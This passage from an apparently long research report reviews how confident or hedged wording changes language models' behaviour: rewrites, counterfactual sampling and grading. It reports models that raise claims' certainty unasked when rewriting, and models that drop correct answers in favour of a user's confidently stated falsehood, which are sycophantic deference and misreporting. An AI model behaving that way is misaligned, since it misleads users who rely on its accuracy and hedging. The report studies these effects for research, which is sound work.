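Another problem with using a model to rewrite for tone is that it can change a claim's certainty without being asked to. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase or restyle single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. None of the instructions called for a change in certainty. A sixth model compared each original with its rewrite, in both orders, and judged which sounded more certain. On average, 30% to 49% of rewrites changed the level of certainty, depending on the model. The figure reached 75% for scientific findings rewritten as news.

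Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, which raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences. On the radiology sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. In one radiology report, a model replaced a hedged list of possible explanations for an empty space behind the breastbone with a plain statement that lung disease had caused it.

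The judge's verdicts deserve some trust. On 240 pairs, their correlation with the human annotators' consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual annotator. But the annotators agreed only weakly with one another about which sentence sounded more confident, so measurements of tone are noisy whether they come from people or the judge.

In a study of tone, this bias would make the hedged rewrites less hedged than intended, which would shrink both the contrast between the two versions and the measured effect. In a study of some other attribute, such as length, a shift in tone would be one of the unintended changes, and RATE would remove it only if it were equally large in both directions. If a text makes several claims, the rewriting model may also make some sound more confident when the researcher meant to leave them alone.

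A second rewrite can also change a claim's certainty again. When Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase their own output, most of the change in certainty in scientific sentences came at the first step. In radiology sentences the changes accumulated, with Claude Haiku 4.5 having raised certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

When the models were told to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 51% to 40%. The instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, which removed the average bias. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty.

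It would be worse still if models made claims sound more certain when they rated those claims as more likely to be true. Confident phrasing would then go with truth, as it did in the careful and careless sources, and the experiment would recreate the confounder it was meant to remove. Belem and colleagues checked for this by having the models assess each scientific claim. The correlation between that assessment and the change in certainty was about −0.1, so a large problem of this kind seems unlikely, at least for scientific sentences.

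Researchers should check the tone of every rewritten pair and discard those that fail, but they should not judge tone by counting words. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) analysed 85 interviews with four public commentators. Using a word list to score the interviews made the investor Ray Dalio appear more emphatic in the months when he was more negative (a correlation of 0.85). The correlation fell to 0.21 when a language model was used to classify each sentence in context. Phrases like "never absolutely totally confident" had counted as highly certain under the word list.

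### Adjusting for everything else

A researcher who distrusts rewriting can use existing confident and hedged texts and adjust statistically for their other differences. The usual method is to represent each text numerically, for example with a language model's embedding, and compare texts whose representations are similar. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) warn in *The Confounder Trap* that this can fail badly, because the embedding also captures the hedging words and so reveals which group a text belongs to. Confident texts end up near other confident texts and hedged texts near other hedged texts, which leaves no similar texts to compare across the two groups.

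The overlap condition fails here. It requires that for any value of the representation, a text could have been either confident or hedged. Let e be the probability that a text is confident given its representation, and let R be the error rate of the best possible guess at a text's tone from that representation. Neubrander and colleagues prove that the share of texts with e between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. If the best guess is wrong for 1 text in 100, at most 10% of the texts have an e between 0.1 and 0.9. For the rest, almost no texts with a similar representation have the opposite tone, so the estimate depends on a few unusual texts.

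Their remedy is to delete or mask the words that define the attribute before building the representation. In simulations with a simple word-count model, 99.98% of texts had an e outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 when the representation came from the full text, compared with 1.7% after masking. With one method of adjustment, masking cut the average squared error of the estimated effect by about four-fifths. Erasing everything in the representation that predicted the attribute gave estimates as bad as no adjustment, because the confounders also predict the attribute and were erased too.

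Neubrander and colleagues also tried the method on confidence, using 8,000 customer complaints about financial companies. Hedged complaints were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a timely response than confident ones. With masking, the difference was −0.6 points (confidence interval −3.5 to 2.3), so the original difference probably came from something other than tone. Companies, not language models, read these complaints. The researchers sorted the complaints with a list of hedges and intensifiers, so Chen's objection to word lists applies here too.

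Matching on a language model's internal activations can cause the same problem. A researcher might try to hold content fixed by choosing confident and hedged prompts that produce similar activations. But activations, like embeddings, can encode words such as "definitely", so matching on them can also reduce the difference in confidence that the researcher wants to study.

Lin and colleagues describe a general trade-off. A rich representation captures more of what affects the response, which they call fidelity, but it leaves less overlap. They bound the error that comes from leaving things out by

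error² ≤ σ² × ν² × C₁² × C₂²

where σ² measures how badly the representation predicts the response, ν² is large when overlap is poor, and C₁ and C₂ are the researcher's own guesses at how much the omitted features matter. The bound can show that an estimate would survive a moderate omission. It can't show that the omission was moderate.

### "Might be" asserts less than "is"

Even a perfect rewrite faces an objection specific to confidence, which is that changing how confident a claim sounds also changes the claim. "Sydney might be the capital" means only that this is possible, so someone who knows little about Australia could say it sincerely without being wrong, which is not true of "Sydney is the capital".

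By contrast, for measurement purposes, Belem and colleagues treat "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" as one claim at two levels of certainty. But they worry about lost hedges because a doctor might act on the stronger version, which suggests that a doctor would learn different things from the two versions.

The objection that hedging also changes a claim's accuracy is strongest when a model grades text. A judge model that marks down "Sydney is definitely the capital" more heavily than "Sydney might be the capital" may be grading accurately, since the hedged sentence is less wrong. The objection is weaker when the prompt contains the claim and the model then has to name Australia's capital. The correct answer is the same whichever sentence the prompt contains, so the outcome always concerns the core claim. An experiment should therefore never measure endorsement by asking the model whether it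 agrees with the sentence.

The choice of sentence pair also matters:

| Pair | What happens to the claim | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney might be the capital" / "Sydney is definitely the capital" | It goes from possible to certain | Tone and strength of claim together |
| "I think Sydney is the capital" / "I'm sure Sydney is the capital" | The core claim stays the same | The speaker's stated certainty |
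| "Sydney is the capital" / "Sydney is definitely the capital" | It stays the same | Emphasis alone, a small contrast |

If all three pairs produce a shift, tone probably matters in its own right. If only the first does, it is more likely that the model read "might" correctly. None of the pairs removes the difficulty entirely, because "I'm sure" also reports a fact about the speaker, and in the phrasing-as-evidence graph tone has its effect through that fact. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable when changing a quality like helpfulness, and say that the instruction to the rewriting model should specify the intended change as precisely as possible.

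### What one answer would have been

A counterfactual comparison must also hold chance fixed. If a model has just rejected "Sydney might be the capital", the question is whether it would have accepted a confident version of that sentence given the same randomness.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. One way to draw a token with exactly those probabilities is to add a separate random number G, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each token's score and take the token with the highest total. All the randomness is then in the Gs, because the scores depend only on the prompt and the model. The counterfactual answer is the one produced when the scores change and the Gs stay the same.

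*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked its favourite colour and answers that it is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh randomness, it might thank the user for asking. With the original noise, it continues that purple is the colour of lavender. Reusing the random seed isn't enough to keep the noise the same, because an edited input can have a different number of tokens, and the random draws then no longer line up with the words. Chatzi and colleagues store the random number generator's state for each token and regenerate the same noise from it.

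If the noise wasn't stored, we can still infer what it might have been. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this in *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, an earlier version of the Gumbel paper already mentioned. They draw a noise value G for the token the model chose, then draw values for the other tokens from a Gumbel distribution, truncated so that none of them could have scored higher than the chosen token. Similarly, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise behind generated student writing, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise, so that the new text stays close to the old one.

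Replaying noise also reveals aliasing inside the model. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues steered a model's activations from male towards female, then regenerated 500 short biographies with the inferred noise. All the pronouns were female in 52% of the new versions. The steering also changed some people's jobs. One assistant professor who had taught marketing and entrepreneurship now taught early childhood education. A vector meant to add confidence could change other qualities in the same way.

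### A worked example

Suppose a model endorses a claim 18% of the time when it is hedged and 50% of the time when it is confident, which corresponds to K = −1.5 in the separate-effects and phrasing-as-evidence graphs. If the model has just rejected the hedged version, what is the chance that it would have endorsed the confident version?

When the model can only endorse or reject a claim, only the difference between the two Gumbel numbers matters. That difference has the standard logistic distribution, so it serves as U in the rule that the model endorses the claim if L + U > 0. The model endorses the hedged claim if U is above 1.5 and the confident one if U is above 0. It rejects the hedged claim when U is below 1.5, which happens in 82% of draws. In 32% of all draws, U is between 0 and 1.5, so the model rejects the hedged claim but would have endorsed the confident one. The probability that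 a rejected hedged claim would have been endorsed if phrased confidently is therefore 32/82, or 39%.

Someone who simply runs the confident prompt again, with fresh randomness, will see an endorsement half the time and might conclude that 50% of the rejections would have flipped. The two rates by themselves permit a whole range of answers. They fix how many draws end in an endorsement under each wording, but not which draws these are. Out of 100 draws:

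| Assumption about the randomness | Endorse under both wordings | Endorse only if confident | Endorse only if hedged | Hedged rejections that flip | Confident endorsements that needed the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise added to the scores | 18 | 32 | 0 | 39% | 64% |
| Fresh noise each time | 9 | 41 | 9 | 50% | 82% |
| As little overlap as possible | 0 | 50 | 18 | 61% | 100% |

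The two rates imply minimums that hold however the randomness works. At least 39% of the rejections of the hedged claim would have become endorsements if the claim had been phrased confidently, and at least 64% of the endorsements of the confident claim depended on its confident phrasing. These minimums are enough for many purposes.

More experiments will not narrow the range. Every row of the table predicts an endorsement rate of 18% for hedged wording and 50% for confident wording, and each run of the model uses one prompt, so it shows the response to only one wording. A sampler could draw a random number between 0 and 1, then endorse the hedged claim if the number is below 0.18 and the confident claim if it is above 0.5. This reproduces both rates and gives the third row. Anyone with the code of a particular system could replay its random numbers with the other wording, but the result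 would describe the sampling code, which an engineer could replace without changing any of the model's probabilities.

The choice has to rest on an assumption. Chatzi and colleagues favour Gumbel noise because it has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose a model gives token A a 60% chance and token B 40%, and picks A. If a change to the prompt raises A to 70% and lowers B to 30%, stability requires that the model would still have picked A, because the change did not favour B. This seems reasonable, and with two outputs it leads directly to 39%.

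Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that other noise models are stable too, so they add an argument from choice theory. If sampling adds independent noise from one distribution to fixed scores, and there are more than two options, then only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models use. With two options the noise need not be Gumbel, but any noise of this form gives 39%, because raising the score for endorsement can only turn rejections into endorsements. The argument still assumes that the randomness comes from noise added to scores, which experiments can't check.

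Counterfactuals also depend on whether the random noise is attached to words or to meanings. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out that noise on tokens is tied to the words and not to what they mean. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the token noise from the first scene makes option 2 more likely in the second, so a cautious player turns reckless. The same could happen in a test of endorsement if "B" stands for "true" in one prompt and "false" in another. The paper recommends defining a variable for the meaning of the action, computing its counterfactual value, and only then choosing words that fit. This report's worked example does something similar but simpler by treating endorsement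 itself as the outcome. Someone must then decide which answers count as endorsing a claim, and an answer like "some people say so" will be hard to classify.

The average effect of confident wording is still 32 percentage points in all three rows, and estimating it requires only the two rates.

### Text pairs from an explicit causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) controls both the text and the randomness by generating its texts from scratch. It defines structural causal models for three kinds of document: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each model has at least eight concepts, such as age, education and work experience, with an equation and a noise term for each. GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values, a persona and a template (an outline taken from real documents),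 with the persona and template both randomly chosen. It runs at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most likely next word, so the same inputs give the same text.

To make a counterfactual, the researchers keep the recorded noise, persona and template, set one concept to a new value, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. This gives a pair of texts whose difference has a known cause. They can then run a model on both texts, and the change in its prediction is the effect that any explanation of the model should recover.

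Toker and colleagues used these pairs to grade eight methods of explaining what influences a model's predictions. The best method searched existing texts for the closest match with the desired value of the concept, using a small model trained on the same prediction task to judge closeness. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ranked pairs of concept changes correctly 74% of the time. Asking a language model to edit the text did worse, at 0.55 and 49%. On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, model-written edits had beaten matching. People had written that benchmark's reference texts by editing the originals, and Toker and colleagues suspect that language models did well there because they are good at imitating human editors. An edit that looks right to a person may still differ from the text that the causal process would have produced.

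The success of matching doesn't contradict the Confounder Trap, because the candidate texts came from the same causal model as the originals. Ordinary confident and hedged texts come from many different processes, so a researcher who matches them has no guarantee that they share a causal model.

*LIBERTy* has no dataset on confident phrasing, but its approach would suit one. A graph might include the writer's expertise, the truth of the claim, its tone and the amount of detail. Researchers would have to decide whether to draw an arrow from tone to detail. With the arrow, switching to confident wording also changes the detail, so comparing the two texts measures the total effect of tone; without it, the detail stays the same and the comparison measures the effect of tone alone. People who ask a model for "a more confident version" usually leave this decision to the model without noticing.

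The method needs temperature 0 to keep chance fixed, which is awkward here because Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty, mostly increases, at that setting than with ordinary sampling. Toker and colleagues chose it because they saw no way to track the randomness of ordinary sampling from one text to its counterfactual. Recording the Gumbel noise makes this possible, so a dataset about tone could use an ordinary temperature and replay the noise, provided that researchers can see the scores of the model writing the texts.

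## How confident claims in a prompt change a model's answer

Language models are usually more likely to adopt a claim when it is worded confidently and less likely when it is hedged. The size of the effect ranges from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, depending on the model, the speaker and what else the prompt asks for. Few of the experiments vary both the truth of a claim and how confident it sounds. Together, the experiments rule out the truth-only graph for particular models, but they provide much less evidence about the other four graphs.

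### Markers before the model's own answer

*Navigating the Grey Area* reports one of the earliest experiments on epistemic markers, which it divides into weakeners and strengtheners. The researchers added 50 markers to trivia questions, so that "What is the capital of France?" became "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and had GPT-3 finish the sentence. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after weakeners and 40% after strengtheners. Factive verbs caused most of the gap. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's..." led to 14% accuracy, while many other markers led to perfect scores.

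The gap was smaller in a more capable model. On one set of questions, GPT-3 scored 7.6 percentage points higher after hedges than after phrases like "I'm certain", and GPT-4 scored 2.9 points higher. In log-odds, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.19.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the Stack Exchange part of The Pile, a public collection of training text. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appear 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appear 222 times per million words in questions and 436 in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often suggest it politely. Similarly, when prompts stated confidence as a number, accuracy was usually highest at 70% to 90% and dropped at 100%. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" in the training text, 44 came with a negation, as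 in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

The prompts in this experiment contain no claim for the model to endorse. "I'm certain it's..." names no capital, so the marker acts as the start of the model's own answer. Only the common-source graph, in which wording changes the model's guess about the writer, covers this case. But the effect would have the opposite sign to the invented coefficient, because confident wording made GPT-3's answers worse. The explanation from training text is plausible, but it rests on a correlation, since the researchers did not train a model on text with the frequencies reversed.

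### Hedged and emphatic claims

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put claims in the prompt. Their benchmark, EoBench, has 3,462 facts, each paired with a false alternative, such as London as the capital of France. Each falsehood appears in 19 forms, including a plain statement, an emphatic one ("definitely") and a hedged one ("might be"). Others appeal to an authority, report a rumour, or adopt a tone such as sarcasm or the voice of someone talking to a child.

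After reading the claim, the model answers two yes-or-no questions, whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. "No" then "yes" counts as following the context, and "yes" then "no" counts as following memory. Asking both ways guards against a bias towards the word "no". The context-following rate is

CFR = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of items on which the model followed the context and M the number on which it followed memory. All other answers drop out. Du and colleagues kept only the facts that a model got right in both directions without the claim, so each claim contradicted the model's stored knowledge. They ran 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed 16, after discarding two that knew too few of the facts.

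They ranked the 19 forms by how persuasive each was, averaged the ranks across models, and compared the averages with what random shuffling would produce. Hedged claims, counterfactuals, rhetorical questions and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes...") ranked significantly lower than chance. Six forms ranked significantly higher, including appeals to authority, formal language and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", but not emphatic claims.

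A model that fitted the truth-only graph would respond to all 19 forms alike, so these rankings count against that graph. Hedging also seems to reduce a claim's influence more than emphasis increases it, but the rankings can't establish this, because each form's rank depends on the other 18. For example, emphatic claims could have more influence than plain ones in every model and still rank in the middle.

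The six also included suppositions, which makes it unclear what the rate measures. "Suppose London is the capital of France" sets up an imaginary scenario, so a "yes" to London need not mean that the model's estimate of the truth has changed. "Remember that..." may likewise work as an instruction. These forms fit the separate-effects graph, where the answer changes and the estimate doesn't, at least as well as they fit the phrasing-as-evidence graph.

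EoBench is also limited to false claims that contradict what the model knows, so it can't be used to test whether hedging weakens a true claim or how the effect varies across the full range of K. Each form varies only one linguistic dimension, so the benchmark doesn't include combinations such as an emphatic rumour or a hedged appeal to authority.

A speaker's stated certainty sometimes has little effect on a model's answer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted a Qwen model's behaviour by only about 0.01 in a task about colours. Cues about a claim's source had larger effects, as did the contrast between "definitely" and "unverified rumor", though "unverified rumor" describes the claim's source as well as the speaker's certainty. On this task, the model's response to first-person certainty is close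 to the truth-only graph's prediction.

### Tone, speaker and argument

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found a much larger effect in another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-27B. Ni took 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening runs and added a note recommending a wrong option. The note was either assertive ("The answer is B.") or hedged ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure."). It came from the session's organiser, a named professor or another participant, and sometimes a false but persuasive argument followed it. Without a note, the model was wrong 0.9% of the time. Compared with hedged wording, assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 percentage points when the note stood alone and by 27 when the argument followed it.

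Tone was the only difference within each comparison, so the truth-only graph is wrong for this model. The gap between 16 and 27 looks like an interaction between tone and argument, but it nearly disappears in log-odds. Ni gives the error rate for every combination of speaker, tone and position. Converting those rates, which is a new calculation on pooled data, gives these average shifts from hedged to assertive wording:

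| Who signs the note | Note alone | Note with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| Session organiser | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Professor | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Another participant | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The separate-effects, phrasing-as-evidence and common-source graphs predict a constant shift. The weighting graph predicts a smaller shift when something else has already moved the model towards the claim, unless the argument works by making the claim itself more convincing.

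Tone mattered about twice as much when the note came from the organiser or the professor as when it came from another participant. None of the five graphs includes the speaker, but a Bayesian reader could behave this way if confidence predicted accuracy better for organisers than for other participants. The same pattern would appear if the model deferred to confident authorities without changing its estimate of whether the claim is true, so the pattern doesn't show whether the model treats phrasing as evidence or phrasing affects its answer separately.

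Other evidence suggests that models discount what people claim about themselves. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested how the way a user presents an opinion affects 14 models. Whether users called themselves experts changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, while attributing the opinion to different outside sources, such as a friend, an article or an unnamed expert, changed it much more. This matches the contrast suspected earlier between claims about oneself and reports about others.

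In Ni's experiment, even the hedged note naming a wrong option raised the error rate, from 0.9% with no note to an average of about 8% when the hedged note appeared alone. In log-odds, the hedged note added about 2.3 and assertive wording added roughly another 1.3, so naming a wrong option had more effect than the note's tone. The toy equations treat a hedged claim as adding nothing, which is wrong for this model.

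The note's position also changed these figures. A note without an argument did the most harm after the answer options, just before the model replied, while a note with an argument did the most harm before the question. The effect of tone ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 across the 18 combinations, and its direction seems more reliable than its size. Ni also tested notes in a prompt written by someone who had not seen the original. The effects were smaller, and only the tone effect kept the same direction however Ni counted unfinished answers.

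### Asking the model to check

People often add "please check this" to a claim, which should give the model's stored knowledge more influence on its answer. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested this with questions in six African languages and seven open-weight models. In 1,415 cases where a model had answered correctly, a follow-up message named a wrong option, either as a possibility ("Candidate answer: ...") or as a fact ("Correct answer: ..."), with or without a request to verify it independently. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong option, averaged over three wordings of the messages. The log-odds were calculated for this report from those pooled rates.

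| | Presented as a possibility | Presented as correct | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request to verify | 54.1% (log-odds 0.16) | 74.7% (1.08) | 0.92 |
| Request to verify | 26.8% (−1.00) | 67.0% (0.71) | 1.71 |

Assertive wording had nearly twice the effect in log-odds when the message also asked for verification, so the interaction isn't just an artifact of the percentage scale. If the effects of tone and the request simply added in log-odds, the rate with both would be 48%, not the observed 67%. In the weighting graph, assertive wording should close the same fraction of the distance between the model's log-odds and a ceiling of 3, with or without the request. It closes 32% of the distance without the request and 43% with it. A constant 32% would give a rate of 57%, which is closer than 48% but still too low. A ceiling of about 1.5 would match all four rates, but that is weak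 evidence for the graph, because the ceiling can be set freely and there is only one mismatch to fit.

Pooling rates across cases can also create an interaction that no individual case has. Suppose assertive wording adds 1.5 to the log-odds in every case. If all cases start at 0, the pooled rate goes from 50% to 82%, and the pooled shift is 1.5. If half start at −3 and half at +3, the pooled rate goes from 50% to 59%, and the pooled shift is only 0.35. If the request to verify made the models behave more alike, assertive wording would therefore appear to have a stronger effect even if its effect in each case stayed the same. Awuni and colleagues' rates are evidence against a purely additive graph but don't rule it out.

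The table also shows that asking for verification reduced switching less when the message was assertive, by 8 percentage points when it called the option correct and by 27 when it presented the option as a possibility. This suggests that the influence of stored knowledge varies with the prompt, which none of the five graphs allows. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) similarly found that models challenged false statements less often when users were seeking information than when users asked for verification, even when the models could identify the error. An extended graph would need an arrow from the request to the weight on K, and perhaps another from confident phrasing to that weight.

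Two features of the *AfriSyCo* experiment limit what it shows about tone. "Candidate answer" and "Correct answer" differ in what they assert as well as in how sure they sound, the same difficulty as with "might be" and "is". The size of the effect also depended heavily on the wording and the model, so a coefficient on confident phrasing applies only to the model and wording tested. The effect was 42.5 percentage points for the "Candidate answer" pair but 20.1 for a pair that began "Consider..." and "Treat...". Across models, it ranged from 9.2 to 47.0 points. In one test in the Twi language, a paraphrase cut Qwen3-8B's switching rate from 70.8% to 4.2%.

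### When more certainty backfires

Bhalla and Gligorić nudged six models towards particular answers at three levels of certainty, roughly "maybe", "probably" and "certainly". The tasks were moral dilemmas, choices between two written answers, and debate questions. Their score compares a model's answers after nudges in opposite directions. Scores generally rose with certainty, though not always by much. On the moral dilemmas, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.54, 0.68 and 0.70 for plain statements at the three levels. With "maybe" nudges, it gave an answer 3.5 times as often when nudged towards it as when nudged away from it. With "certainly" nudges, the ratio was 5. As in Ni's experiment, the hedged version already produced most of the effect.

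Some scores moved the other way. When the nudge ended in a tag such as "isn't it?", Llama 4 Scout's score on choices between written answers fell from 0.21 to 0.10 as certainty rose. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.35 at the highest level of certainty, and −0.97 when the nudge was a question. At −0.97, the model said "yes" about nine times as often after a nudge away from "yes" as after one towards it.

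None of the graphs produces this reversal with the coefficients used so far. The weighting graph can reverse, but only when K is above 3, and K is probably much closer to 0 for debate questions because they have no settled answer. A negative coefficient on phrasing would produce the reversal in the separate-effects, phrasing-as-evidence or common-source graph. Such a coefficient could be rational if people who push hardest on contested questions are less often right. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that very certain questions trigger a kind of counter-pressure. The model may also have misread the wording. After a question such as "Isn't it certainly not the case?", a "yes" might mean that the user is right but be scored as "yes" to the original question.

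The largest scores also need caution. Mistral scored 5.97 on one kind of emphatic command, which would mean choosing the suggested answer almost a million times as often. But the formula adds 0.000001 to both rates to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that chose the answer 93% of the time after one nudge and never after the other would score 5.97. Such a score reflects the size of that constant as much as the strength of the wording.

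### Whether stored knowledge protects a model

A model that has strong knowledge of the answer should be harder to mislead, which could happen in two ways. A false claim might push the model just as hard, but the model starts so far from endorsing the claim that it still doesn't endorse it. Or the push might be weaker. All five graphs allow for a distant starting point, but none predicts a weaker push when a claim contradicts strong knowledge, and the weighting graph predicts a stronger one.

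Du and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Context versus prior knowledge in language models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and others, 2024), which examined what makes a model follow the prompt rather than its memory. The factors included how prominent the subject was in the training data and how certain the context sounded. On EoBench, larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones. Du and colleagues speculate that this is because larger models can store more knowledge and so have stronger priors.

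Later studies also find that models change their answers more often when they are uncertain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, gave three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. When the user said "I believe the answer is..." and named the wrong one, at most 12.1% of initially correct answers became wrong, compared with up to 56.1% of initially uncertain ones. The 56.1% was for Qwen-Plus with reasoning switched on, and reasoning raised the rate for uncertain answers in all three models. Some uncertain answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, so the user's belief may not account for all of the 56.1%.

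Ni's data can be used to compare the size of the push itself. Besides the 300 questions that the model reliably got right, Ni tested 100 borderline ones, which the model got right in three to five of the seven runs. The table shows error rates after assertive notes, averaged over position and speaker, and the log-odds shifts calculated from these pooled rates.

| Questions | No note | Wrong note | Shift | Wrong note with false argument | Shift |
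|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right | 0.9% | 13.6% | 2.9 | 52.7% | 4.8 |
| Borderline | 14.8% | 46.1% | 1.6 | 70.0% | 2.6 |

The model ended up wrong less often on the questions it knew well, but the note pushed it more on those questions than on the borderline ones. If the note had added 2.9 on the borderline questions too, the error rate there would have been about 75%, not 46%. The weighting graph fits better than a constant push. With its ceiling of 3, the weight on the claim is 0.37 for the well-known questions and 0.34 for the borderline ones.

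This is the best support for the weighting graph among these experiments, but it is modest. The 0.9% baseline is only about eight wrong answers in 900. The error rate counts every wrong answer, though the note names only one option. Borderline questions may also vary more in difficulty, which would shrink their pooled shift. The experiment compares an assertive note with no note, so it is evidence about how claims combine with stored knowledge, but not direct evidence about tone. Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis, where models that favoured their first answer by a wider margin responded more to assertive wording.

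*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that knowing a fact gives a model any protection against a user's confident claims. It gave seven models 2,000 true statements, once with the user saying "I know that this statement is factually correct" and once with "incorrect" instead, and measured how often a model judged the statement the same way both times. In a separate neutral run, the user claimed not to know whether the statement was correct. Most models were more consistent on statements they had wrongly called false in the neutral run than on those they had rightly called true. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception.

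Lee and Chowdhary compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know less feel more certain. But a wrong answer in the neutral run does not mean that K is near 0. A model may call a true statement false because it firmly remembers something else, or correctly call a statement true only because it sounds plausible. The models' confidence scores in the neutral run support this reading. Most models held their judgment more often when they had been more confident. For example, the confidence of OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 89% on judgments it held and 71% on those it changed. GPT-4o mini showed the reverse pattern. K predicts resistance better as a continuous measure of the model's own leaning than as a label for whether the model was right.

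Other text in the prompt may also protect a model from a wrong claim. Ni added a wrong note to borderline questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the model was then wrong 27.6% of the time. When the prompt also showed the model's own earlier reasoning and answer, the rate fell to 1.9%, and attributing the same text to another participant worked about as well. Showing the earlier reasoning also made mistakes harder to correct. A note with the right answer corrected 80.2% of the model's mistakes, but only 23.3% when the prompt included its own mistaken reasoning.

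### Crossing truth with phrasing

An experiment can separate the effects of a claim's truth and its tone only if it tests the claim in all four combinations of true or false and hedged or confident. Few of these experiments test all four.

| Experiment | Truth of the claims | Wording | Crosses truth with phrasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | False only | 19 forms, including hedged and emphatic | No |
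| Ni | Tone varied only for wrong advice | Hedged and assertive | No |
| Bhalla and Gligorić | No correct answer exists | Three levels of certainty | No |
| Lee and Chowdhary | True and false | Always "I know" | No |
| Liu and colleagues | True and false | Always "I believe" | No |
| Awuni and colleagues, main experiment | False only | Possibility or fact | No |
| Awuni and colleagues, follow-up | True and false | Endorsement, or mention with a request to verify | Partly |
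| Seo and colleagues | True and false | "Very sure" and "not very sure" | Yes |

In their follow-up, Awuni and colleagues took 2,626 cases in which the model's first answer had been wrong and suggested either the correct option or a false one. Endorsing the option had almost the same extra effect whether it was correct or false, with a difference of 1.1 percentage points and an interval that included zero. This result is less informative than it looks because the models had just failed these questions, so their stored knowledge gave little sign of which option was correct. Truth acts only through K in all five graphs, so they all predict a small difference here. The two wordings also differed in more than tone, because one of them included a request to verify.

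Seo and colleagues come closest to the full design. They asked 14 models 42,608 factual questions, with a user who suggested the correct or an incorrect answer and was "very sure" or "not very sure" of it. The user's certainty was one of the three aspects of framing that changed accuracy most. "Not very sure" was the least persuasive of the 21 framings, whether the user's opinion was correct or incorrect. So tone affects both true and false claims, as the four graphs with an arrow from phrasing predict.

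When the opinion was correct, its certainty mattered most on the hardest questions and steadily less on easier ones. The weighting graph predicts this, but so does any graph that adds a constant in log-odds, because a model that already answers correctly has little room to improve. When the opinion was incorrect, certainty had little effect at any level of difficulty. This doesn't show that confident falsehoods persuade less than confident truths, because Seo and colleagues defined the hardest questions as those that three reference models all got wrong. Accuracy on them is low before anyone offers an opinion, so a false opinion can hardly lower it, however persuasive it is.

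The hedge is also unusually strong. Unlike "I think it's Sydney", "I am not very sure that the answer is Sydney" can imply that the speaker suspects it is somewhere else. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the model treating the sentence as mild evidence against the claim. Researchers could count how often the model adopts the user's answer, correct or not, and convert those rates to log-odds at each level of K. This would remove the floor on hard questions and show whether the effect of tone stays constant, as three of the graphs predict, or shrinks as K rises, as in the weighting graph.

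## How confident wording changes the scores that models give

Language models also grade text. A judge model is prompted to pick the better of two answers or to mark an answer right or wrong. A reward model scores a text to predict how much people would like it. In both cases, the confident phrasing is in the text being graded, and the outcome is the grade.

Tone can legitimately affect that verdict, because a confident falsehood is more wrong than a hedged one.

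### What a good grader would do with tone

Suppose, for illustration, that "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra" expresses 60% confidence in the answer and "It's Canberra" expresses 95%. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). If the answer is right, the penalty is 0.16 for the hedged version and 0.0025 for the plain one. If it is wrong, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.90. A grader who is unsure of the answer should prefer the plain version only if the grader puts the chance that the answer is right above 77.5%, the midpoint between 60% and 95%.

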